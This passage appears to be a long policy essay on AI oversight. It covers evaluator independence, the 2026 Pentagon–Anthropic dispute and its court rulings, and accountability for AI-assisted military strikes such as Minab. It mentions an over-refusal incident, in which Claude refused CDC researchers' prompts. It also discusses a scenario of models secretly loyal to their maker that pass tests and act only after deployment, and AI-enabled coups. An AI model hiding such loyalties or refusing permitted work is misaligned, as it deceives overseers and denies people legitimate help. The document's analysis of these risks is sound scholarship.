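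Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly conclude that a supervisor must use its powers as well as hold them, but this leaves out why using them was difficult. The most severe step against a bank is to withdraw its licence, which at a bank the size of Credit Suisse could have set off the panic the supervisor was trying to prevent. FINMA also couldn't fine banks, a useful intermediate power that it asked for afterwards. Without intermediate powers, a supervisor will usually keep sending warnings rather than risk a catastrophe.

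An AI supervisor would have one advantage over a bank supervisor. It could block new models fairly often, because customers could keep using the old ones and would miss only an improvement, without losing any savings. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and companies already rely on would be much more like closing a bank. This is a strong reason to stop a model before release, or before training, when doing so would cause little disruption.

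Another difference is that bank supervisors keep many concerns confidential because a public warning can start a run on the bank. A warning about an AI model can't start a run, so evaluators can publish far more, except for trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

In other respects the AI supervisor's job is harder. Banks report a capital ratio, which compares their own funds with the risks they have taken, and regulators can act when it falls below a set level. There is no equally accepted measure of an AI model's danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead require the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, so that others can review them. Under such a rule, Credit Suisse's supervisor might have had to explain each year why another warning was enough, though the record could not have shown which year was the last chance to act.

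The analogy does offer some hope that supervision could start with a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that American banks supervised each other by agreement before the country set up a central bank. When rumours spread, New York's clearing house inspected its members, and it could suspend or expel any that failed inspection. Expulsion presumably hurt because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with each other. AI laboratories have no equivalent body. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, customers and suppliers of computing power could make supervision a condition of doing business. The suppliers probably have the most leverage over training, although some of them also develop models or invest in the laboratories.

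### Capture, scarce expertise and rivals

Companies currently choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* reported that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic answered that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. Anthropic's terms for METR, announced ten days later, were considerably better, so outside pressure may have helped.

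AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, tries to keep evaluators independent of the companies they evaluate. It would bar AI companies from owning their evaluators, doing other significant business with them or making payment depend on the findings. It also wants each company to host several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. It can be hard to tell an independent evaluator from a contractor. For example, OpenAI's own staff are the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

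Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body that would take no more than 20% of its funding from any one contributor, so it would need at least five contributors. If it had exactly five, each paying an equal share, and one withdrew over a decision it disliked, the other four would each be providing 25%, which is over the limit. The body would need more funders or a reserve before it could make decisions its funders dislike without risking a breach.

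Even an honest evaluator may not have enough people. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who can draw on decades of established practice. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but training skilled people takes longer than raising money.

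Some protections against capture and leaks make the shortage worse. Companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. The people who understand these systems best have often worked for a laboratory, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want a waiting period before staff can move between the supervisor and the laboratory. They accept that the supervisor will always depend partly on the laboratory's expertise, and they aim to reduce that dependence and make it visible. A small team can do more by testing a few important claims thoroughly, which is roughly the approach of Apollo's pilot.

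The hardest objection is that a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its position without making anyone safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that publishing the names and times reveals little about a company's technology and doesn't require it to slow down. The binding stops on training and release would take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories had signed, just as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. This protects the first company to sign, but it also gives any laboratory that dislikes the terms a reason to withhold its signature.

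The objection is weaker for short stops. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and still began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. In most races, a pause of that length would probably not set a developer back much, and it might be long enough to investigate an alert. The objection is stronger for the rule in the earlier example, which added 120 days to every generation.

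Countries face the same problem with fewer ways to check each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. Training runs are harder to count than missiles, and inspectors can't readily tell what code a rival's computers are running, as Lin argued about nuclear systems. Market rules avoid part of this difficulty. The European Commission can apply the same standard to every general-purpose model on sale in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so a company that meets the standard doesn't lose European customers to one that refuses. The rule doesn't cover models that a government builds only for its own use.

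## Who sets the limits when a military buys AI from a company

Governments also buy AI from the companies they regulate, and in those deals the company may be the one that wants limits. A supplier can shape military decisions by training its model to refuse certain tasks, changing the model in an update or writing restrictions into the contract. A government can remove those restrictions, including ones that protect its own citizens. People are in control in both cases, so requiring "human control" doesn't settle which of them should set the limits. Positive control requires a valid order from an authorised person, but somebody still has to decide what that person may order.

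### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in public, and then in two courts, over who sets the limits on the military's use of the company's AI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military users than for the public, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

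Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two limits. It couldn't see what military users asked Claude, so it might never have found out if a unit had broken the terms. It also couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

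The point about surveillance explains why a promise to obey the law didn't satisfy Anthropic. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy records of people's movements and purchases, and an analyst needs a day to turn one person's records into a profile. Profiling 330 million people in a year would take 1.32 million analysts working 250 days each. Legislators would have had little reason to ban something so impractical. An AI system might let a small staff do it, and it would still be legal.

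The Pentagon denied such plans, and a spokesman said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the two sides disagreed more about who could forbid these uses than about whether the military should pursue them.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, believed Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState, a conservative news site, writes in *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic filed media reports identifying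 the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Still, a commander could reasonably worry about having to call a supplier during an operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second.

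Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work, but that the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here".

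Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, but under Hegseth's January order, any company signing a new AI contract would have had to accept the lawful-use clause, whatever protections it added. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in a court brief, in their personal capacities, so the companies' willingness to sell doesn't show that all their staff thought the disputed uses were safe.

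### Two rulings on the same events

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on defence systems, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
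| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Main reason for the Pentagon's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The judge struck down the designation and barred the wider bans | The designation stands |

The appeals court's majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, which is enough under the 2018 law. The judges accepted that the company probably did so "with noble intentions", as quoted by RedState. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with models already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson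 dissented, reasoning that the law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

Both courts could be right about their own statutes, since the wording differs. Their conclusions about motive are much harder to reconcile. The California judge pointed to Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and to a risk memo that Michael wrote only after Hegseth had announced the decision. The appeals court found no connection to Anthropic's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The California case also covered Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis, so the courts may have differed partly because they were judging different actions.

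The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, because nearly every commercial model refuses something. The evidence included Claude's refusal of prompts from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem. Seventeen former national security officials warned in October that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to exclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Still, the majority has a point, because a military needs to know what its software will refuse to do, whatever the supplier's reasons.

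Both rulings remain in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts but can't enforce the wider bans. Even if Anthropic won both cases, the Pentagon could choose another supplier, since the California judge did not order it to buy Claude. Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout, and news reports in the spring said the National Security Agency had begun using the company's Mythos model.

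On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

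### Who has the best claim to decide

The case for letting the government set the limits rests on democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but the public has no such power over Anthropic's directors. A company that makes fighter jets doesn't choose their targets. If every AI supplier set its own limits, soldiers would also have to remember which program would help with which task. And people who like Anthropic's limits might not want a company with very different politics to have the same power.

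A company can reply that it is declining to sell something it considers unsafe, not claiming power over the military, and that the buyer can go elsewhere. The company may also know more than the customer about how its model fails. Anthropic stated its limits openly and offered to help with the transition, which is different from secretly disabling a weapon.

This reply is strong before the buyer depends on the product. It is weaker if the company has no good competitors or if the military has built its daily work around one model, because the threat to withdraw then gives the company real influence. It is weakest for the arrangement Michael described, in which officers would ask the company for permission during an operation. A reasonable division would let a supplier set conditions publicly before it signs but give it no part in individual operations. The government could still buy from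 someone else, but it would not punish the supplier's unrelated business.

Legislation is the best place for limits on both disputed uses. Unlike a contract term, which disappears when the Pentagon changes supplier, a statute binds every supplier and administration until Congress changes it. It would also work through the Pentagon's own clause, because a use that Congress had banned would no longer be a "lawful use". At present, much of what counts as lawful for autonomous weapons depends on a directive the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

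Congress is slow, however. In July the Senate failed even to open debate on a defence bill with provisions on autonomous weapons. Legislators may also write a rule too vague to settle much. Until they act, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits available. That is a good reason to let companies refuse, but it doesn't justify relying on them permanently.

### A design that keeps decisions with the state

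A government can also reduce a supplier's influence by changing how it builds its own AI systems. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines decision sovereignty as the state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when a model changes, what the system refuses, what goes into the records, and who gives final approval. The paper points out that a military can keep a human in the loop and still lack this control if a supplier determines the options the human sees.

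In this design, commercial models are replaceable parts inside software that the state owns. Suppose an analyst wants to find military vehicles in satellite images. The state's software records where the images came from and sends them to one company's model. If that model refuses, the software can send them to another. The output comes back in a standard format, so the rest of the system doesn't depend on which model produced it. The software then applies the state's rules and passes the result to a reviewer. Only an authorised person can turn the result into an order. A separate state-owned log records the model, its version, the request and every human intervention.

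Wei and Shu identify five ways in which a supplier can influence decisions. Their design deals with some of these better than others.

| Supplier's influence | What the design provides | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and restrictive terms | The state's own rules and a choice of models | Rival models may refuse the same task |
| Updates that change behaviour | The state decides when to update and can restore an old version | An old version keeps its old faults |
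| Threats to withdraw | Substitute models and a reduced mode of operation | Staff may need months to adapt |
| Records that only the supplier can see | The state's own log | The log can't show why a model gave an answer |
| Staff habits that form around one product | Policies kept outside the model | Staff may still prefer what they know |

Wei and Shu suggest testing whether a mission could continue after one supplier withdrew or changed its policy. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that the Pentagon could not easily have replaced Claude during a war.

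The design is an untested proposal, and Wei and Shu withhold the details of their own version as trade secrets. A government that bought the controlling software on those terms, from them or anyone else, would depend on a new supplier for the most sensitive part of the system. To avoid that, it would need to build the software itself or at least be able to inspect and change it.

Being able to replace a model doesn't solve the problem of agenda control described earlier. Comparing options from several models would help, provided the models don't all overlook the same ones.

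Because the state would own every rule in this design, it could also remove them all. That is a benefit if the main danger is a company interfering with legitimate orders, but it provides no protection against orders that are themselves dangerous.

### When the people in authority misuse AI

Misuse means a person using a working tool for a harmful or forbidden purpose, and officials can do this too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to process the orders, and enough people to keep the country running. Any of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. If AI systems do that work and obey the leader, the leader no longer needs those people.

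To see how much this might matter, suppose an unlawful plan needs $n$ people, each of whom refuses with probability $r$, and that a single refusal stops it. The plan goes ahead with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

If each person has only a 5% chance of refusing, a plan that needs 100 people goes ahead 0.6% of the time. If AI does the work of 97 of them, the plan goes ahead 86% of the time. Real plots can survive some refusals, and frightened people tend to obey together, so the true difference would be smaller, but AI would still make the plan more likely to go ahead.

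This argument applies to both uses that Anthropic refused. AI could remove a government's need for a very large staff to monitor its whole population, illustrated by the earlier figure of 1.32 million analysts, and its need for soldiers willing to fire on its citizens.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that the head of an AI company could build models that are secretly loyal to him, pass the military's tests, and act on that loyalty only after deployment. They therefore recommend testing models for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent companies. Wei and Shu recommend something similar about suppliers because they don't want any one company to constrain the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the more important benefit is that no single person could control all the systems at once.

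One possible check is to require AI systems to refuse clearly unlawful orders, as soldiers must. This could be powerful, but all copies of a model are likely to respond the same way, so replacing a hundred soldiers with a hundred copies could reduce up to a hundred chances of refusal to roughly one. Whoever controls the training could also train every copy not to refuse.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder for an American company to offer such a safeguard. The majority was concerned that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing things that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). If a model refused an order as unlawful and the Pentagon considered the order lawful, the Pentagon could apparently treat the model's supplier as a risk.

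There are still good reasons to be wary of giving software this role. An order's legality often depends on facts a model can't check, and an enemy could feed the model false evidence that a lawful order was criminal. A narrow list of prohibited actions, such as helping to detain legislators or cancel an election, would avoid most difficult cases. Congress could write that list so that neither the supplier nor the Pentagon sets the limits.

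Another check is to require several people to approve the most dangerous uses. This helps only if they can refuse without losing their jobs. If one minister can dismiss all three officials who must approve a use, they may provide little more protection than one official would. An approver from a court or another branch of government would be more independent. Approvals take time, so the rule could exempt air defence and cover uses such as monitoring citizens or deploying armed machines inside the country.

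An AI-enabled coup is still speculative. Current AI can't replace an army, and people fill nearly all the posts where refusing orders matters. Coups also succeed without AI when enough people support them or are too afraid to resist. For these reasons, an AI-enabled coup is less urgent than some of the failures described earlier. But the rules would have to be in place before AI could make such a coup possible, because a leader who already had an obedient force would have little reason to accept them.

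### Secrecy and access for legislators

All these checks are weaker when the programme is secret. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, calls the problem a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Even the people using an AI system may not understand how it reaches its results, and secrecy prevents the public from seeing how the government uses it. Voters can't object to a surveillance programme they don't know about, and a company such as Anthropic may not know about it either.

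Deeks has suggested borrowing from the American rules on covert action, under which the President must approve an operation and Congress's intelligence committees must be notified. A similar rule for high-risk AI would make an identifiable person responsible for the decision and give some legislators access to the programme without making it public. Those legislators could also see how the Pentagon's lawyers interpret "lawful", which would be especially useful if contracts permit any lawful use.

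Notifying Congress may achieve little by itself. When Hegseth designated Anthropic under the 2010 law, he had to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he had considered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he sent six identical notices that discussed no such measures, and Congress did not ask for more. Legislators from the President's party may not want to challenge him, and those who do may be unable to explain their concerns in public.

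A stronger rule would cut off a programme's funding unless the committees received a complete account by a set date. The committees would also need technical staff with security clearances, who could examine the system's logs instead of relying on the Pentagon's summary. The executive could reasonably object that each extra person increases the risk of a leak, but a few cleared specialists would add little, because the contractors who build and run such systems already employ many more.

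## Finding who is responsible for harm in AI-assisted warfare

Secrecy also makes it harder to establish who was responsible after a strike kills civilians. If AI helped choose the target, even an investigator with access to every file may struggle, because several people will each have made part of the decision and perhaps none of them understood what the software contributed.

### What blaming someone requires

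Before holding a person responsible for harm, philosophers and courts usually ask whether the person helped cause it, knew what might happen or had a duty to find out, and could have acted differently. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists similar conditions for a military commander: free choice, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act.

Suppose an artillery officer shells a hospital after misreading a map. He gave the order, he should have checked the map, and he could have waited. Now suppose that software has labelled the hospital as a barracks. The officer still gives the order, but largely because of data and code that other people produced. He may not know how the software reached its answer and may never be able to find out. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the September hearing in Congress that small changes in input can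 produce very different outputs from statistical AI, according to Army Times. He added that recommendations from complex systems can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. The officer can still refuse, but he is much less likely to if he has one minute to decide and automation bias makes the label look trustworthy.

AI weakens all the conditions for responsibility but doesn't necessarily remove any of them. An officer who relies on software has a duty to learn how it fails, so not knowing is a poor excuse if the officer could have asked.

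### Why there may be nobody to blame, or the wrong person

A responsibility gap occurs when someone suffers harm and no person fully meets the conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn while in use create such gaps. People hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because the maker or operator can predict and control what it does. Neither can fully do this if the machine changes its own behaviour, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them. Society could stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody would be held responsible for some of the harm.

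Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that when such a weapon kills civilians, there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow believed that fighting a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for civilian deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. He meant weapons far more independent than today's targeting software.

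In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official on their own contribution, rather than blame only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. He rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing.

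When many people contributed to a harm, known as the problem of many hands, better records can help an investigator find who was responsible. They cannot close a true responsibility gap, in which nobody could have foreseen or controlled what happened. Most military cases so far appear to be problems of many hands.

American policy doesn't settle how to divide the blame. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle that describes its personnel as "remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use" of AI (quoted in Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*). The principle rules out blaming the software, but it covers a very large number of people.

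Blame may fall on the person closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the nearest human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the institution behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

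Devitt calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", meaning a sane and well-intentioned person whose reduced role in a decision system leaves them without awareness or real choice. Devitt does not hold such a soldier responsible, but argues that a commander who gives in to automation bias has abdicated a duty, which sounds like blame. These judgements are consistent only if it matters who arranged the conditions. A junior analyst usually can't change how long she gets to review a target, but a commander often can.

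### The commander's choice to use the system

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that the commander chose to use an unpredictable system. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. Sparrow had considered a version of this reply, in which an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will go astray and is responsible for taking that risk. He thought the comparison became less fair as the weapon made more of the choices.

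The numbers favour the reply more than Sparrow allowed. Suppose a system wrongly identifies one target in 200, the errors are independent, and a commander orders 1,000 strikes. On average five will hit the wrong place, and the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The commander can be nearly certain that a strike will go wrong, even without being able to predict which one, so it would be odd to call the resulting deaths unforeseeable.

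This works only if the commander knows roughly how often the system fails in the conditions where it is being used. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Maven, the American targeting system, can fall below 30% in desert terrain. A commander who was given only a figure from better conditions has a partial excuse, and some of the responsibility moves to whoever supplied that figure. Choosing to take a risk is different from intending the harm, and every weapon carries some risk. The commander has to answer for whether this risk was reasonable, given what checking would have required.

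### One strike from developer to operator

Suppose an army's software recommends a missile strike on a building that its database lists as an ammunition store. The enemy left two years ago and the building is now a clinic. The software reports 94% confidence, an analyst approves the target, and the missile kills 30 people.

That morning the commander had asked for 300 approved targets within two hours. Five analysts had 600 minutes between them, or two minutes per target. Opening and checking recent satellite images takes six minutes per target, so they could have properly checked only 100.

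| Person | What they knew | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The confidence score ignores the age of a record, as the manual explains | Could have built in a warning about old records |
| Tester | The software was right 96% of the time, on records less than a year old | Could have approved it only for recent records |
| Buyer | A date warning was available, but would cost more and take three months | Could have paid for it or delayed the purchase |
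| Commander | Each target would get about two minutes | Could have shortened the list or postponed fixed targets |
| Analyst | The label, the score and the deadline | Could have rejected the target or marked it unchecked |
| Operator | The coordinates and an approved order | Could have refused only an obviously unlawful order |

The operator is the last person to act and the least likely to have known anything. The analyst bears some responsibility because she could have marked the target as unchecked, but she would have had to mark most of her list the same way. Her name is also on the approval, so she is the likely crumple zone.

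The commander is the decision owner and bears the most responsibility. He knew how little time each check would get, he had the authority to change it, and he could have waited because the building would not move. The buyer is next, for knowingly giving up the warning. The developer has a much better defence if its manual clearly disclosed the weakness than if the company hid it, though whether victims could sue a company is a separate question.

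Each of these people can truthfully say that someone else could also have prevented the strike. Thompson was right to reject that excuse, because if it worked for one of them, it would work for nearly all of them.

### What the law makes of the same facts

Command responsibility is a legal rule that can make a commander guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The International Criminal Court applies it when the commander had effective control over the forces, knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The United States is not a member of that court, but customary law contains a similar rule.

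The rule is hard to apply to the clinic case because it requires an underlying crime. The analyst and the operator honestly believed they were attacking an ammunition store, so they probably committed no crime. If an autonomous weapon had selected the building, no human subordinate could be convicted of choosing it. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander over his own order, but carelessness is not usually enough for a war crime. Some international judges have accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians, while the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Devitt notes that courts compare a commander's judgement with that of a "reasonable military commander". Even if this commander fell short of that standard, he might face only military discipline.

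Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for its armed forces when they break international law, and it owes reparation for the harm. Nobody has to decide whether the buyer, the commander or the analyst was at fault, because all of them acted for the state. The test is whether the army took feasible precautions. Allowing only two minutes for a target that could have waited is strong evidence that it did not.

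Victims can rarely use this rule themselves. International courts usually need the consent of the state concerned, and national courts often refuse to judge a foreign state's military operations. If the army had taken every feasible precaution and still hit the clinic, there might be no breach, and the state might owe nothing. Hehir (2026), who advocates binding rules on autonomous weapons, adds in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that armies weigh civilian harm strike by strike. A thousand strikes that are each judged acceptable could together kill thousands of civilians. The same could happen in a large military campaign without AI, but AI makes such campaigns much quicker to plan.

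### The Iraq strike of 2024

Investigators may not know whether software was involved in a strike. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a deadly drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine learning had helped identify the targets.

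One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The United States accepted that it had killed him unintentionally, and the Air Force's chief of staff signed a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. The letter did not explain what had gone wrong. His brother told Airwars that the family received no compensation from the US military.

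In 2026, Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command about AI. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer makes the first much less reassuring, since an investigation would find no sign of AI if nobody had recorded its use. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't cover the technology used to choose the target.

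So it is still unknown whether AI contributed to al-Rawi's death, and the error may have had nothing to do with software. Even the death count was unclear for a time. Airwars notes in its record of the incident that an earlier American report admitted two civilian deaths that day but did not specify whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria.

### The Minab school

Much more is known about the strike that hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, though most of what has been reported about AI's role comes from unnamed officials. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Weapons analysts identified fragments of an American Tomahawk missile. Estimates of the number killed, most of them children, range from more than 150 to 182, the figure Iranian state media reported.

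By mid-October, officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation had described its findings to Bloomberg, and several outlets relayed the account. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, so the database still listed the school as a military facility. The order for an overwhelming opening attack on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours then left little time to check.

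Staff at Central Command relied on Maven, software made by the company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar, imagery and intercepted communications, and proposes which unit should attack and how. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and some staff expected it to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

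If both accounts are right, the staff thought the software was checking how old the records were, while Palantir thought that was the military's job. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such a check was apparently feasible, though this doesn't show that Palantir had promised one.

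These accounts give no evidence that AI decided by itself to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to strike. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources held people responsible. Lawfare published an argument that the real fault was the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. These views are compatible with the Bloomberg account, because relying on software to do a job it wasn't doing is a human error. It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. A person working from the same database would have seen the same false entry, but with hours to prepare the list, they might have looked at a recent image and noticed the playground.

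Minab is also a clear case of many hands. According to The New York Times (2026), the investigators examined the work of Central Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that supplies satellite imagery. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers. The analyst in 2019 seems to have done the job properly, and whoever decided not to connect the two systems may have left long before the war.

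A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding isn't binding, and prosecutors would still have to prove in a criminal court that particular people were guilty. A White House spokeswoman rejected the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. It went to Central Command in April, and officials have said for months that it is nearly complete. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since.

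### The staff who were meant to prevent and investigate harm

No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the attack, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. These teams map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. They came out of a 2022 Pentagon plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department was meant to finish by the end of September 2025.

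In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that the department had fully met none of the objectives by that date. In February 2025 it had mostly completed seven and partly completed four, but that month two senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the work. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme stopped anyway. The steering committee did not meet after December 2024. The Army stopped funding a database of civilian-harm incidents, due to start on 1 October 2025, and instructors who taught staff to challenge mistaken target identifications. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to run, lost many of its staff and leaders.

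The watchdog concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with its legally required policy on civilian casualties. It also blamed problems that had put the programme behind before the cuts, including slow hiring and weak direction from the steering committee. The Joint Staff disputed parts of the findings and said the department still met its legal duties. The Pentagon's policy chief did not accept that he needed a plan to ensure compliance, and both recommendations remained unresolved.

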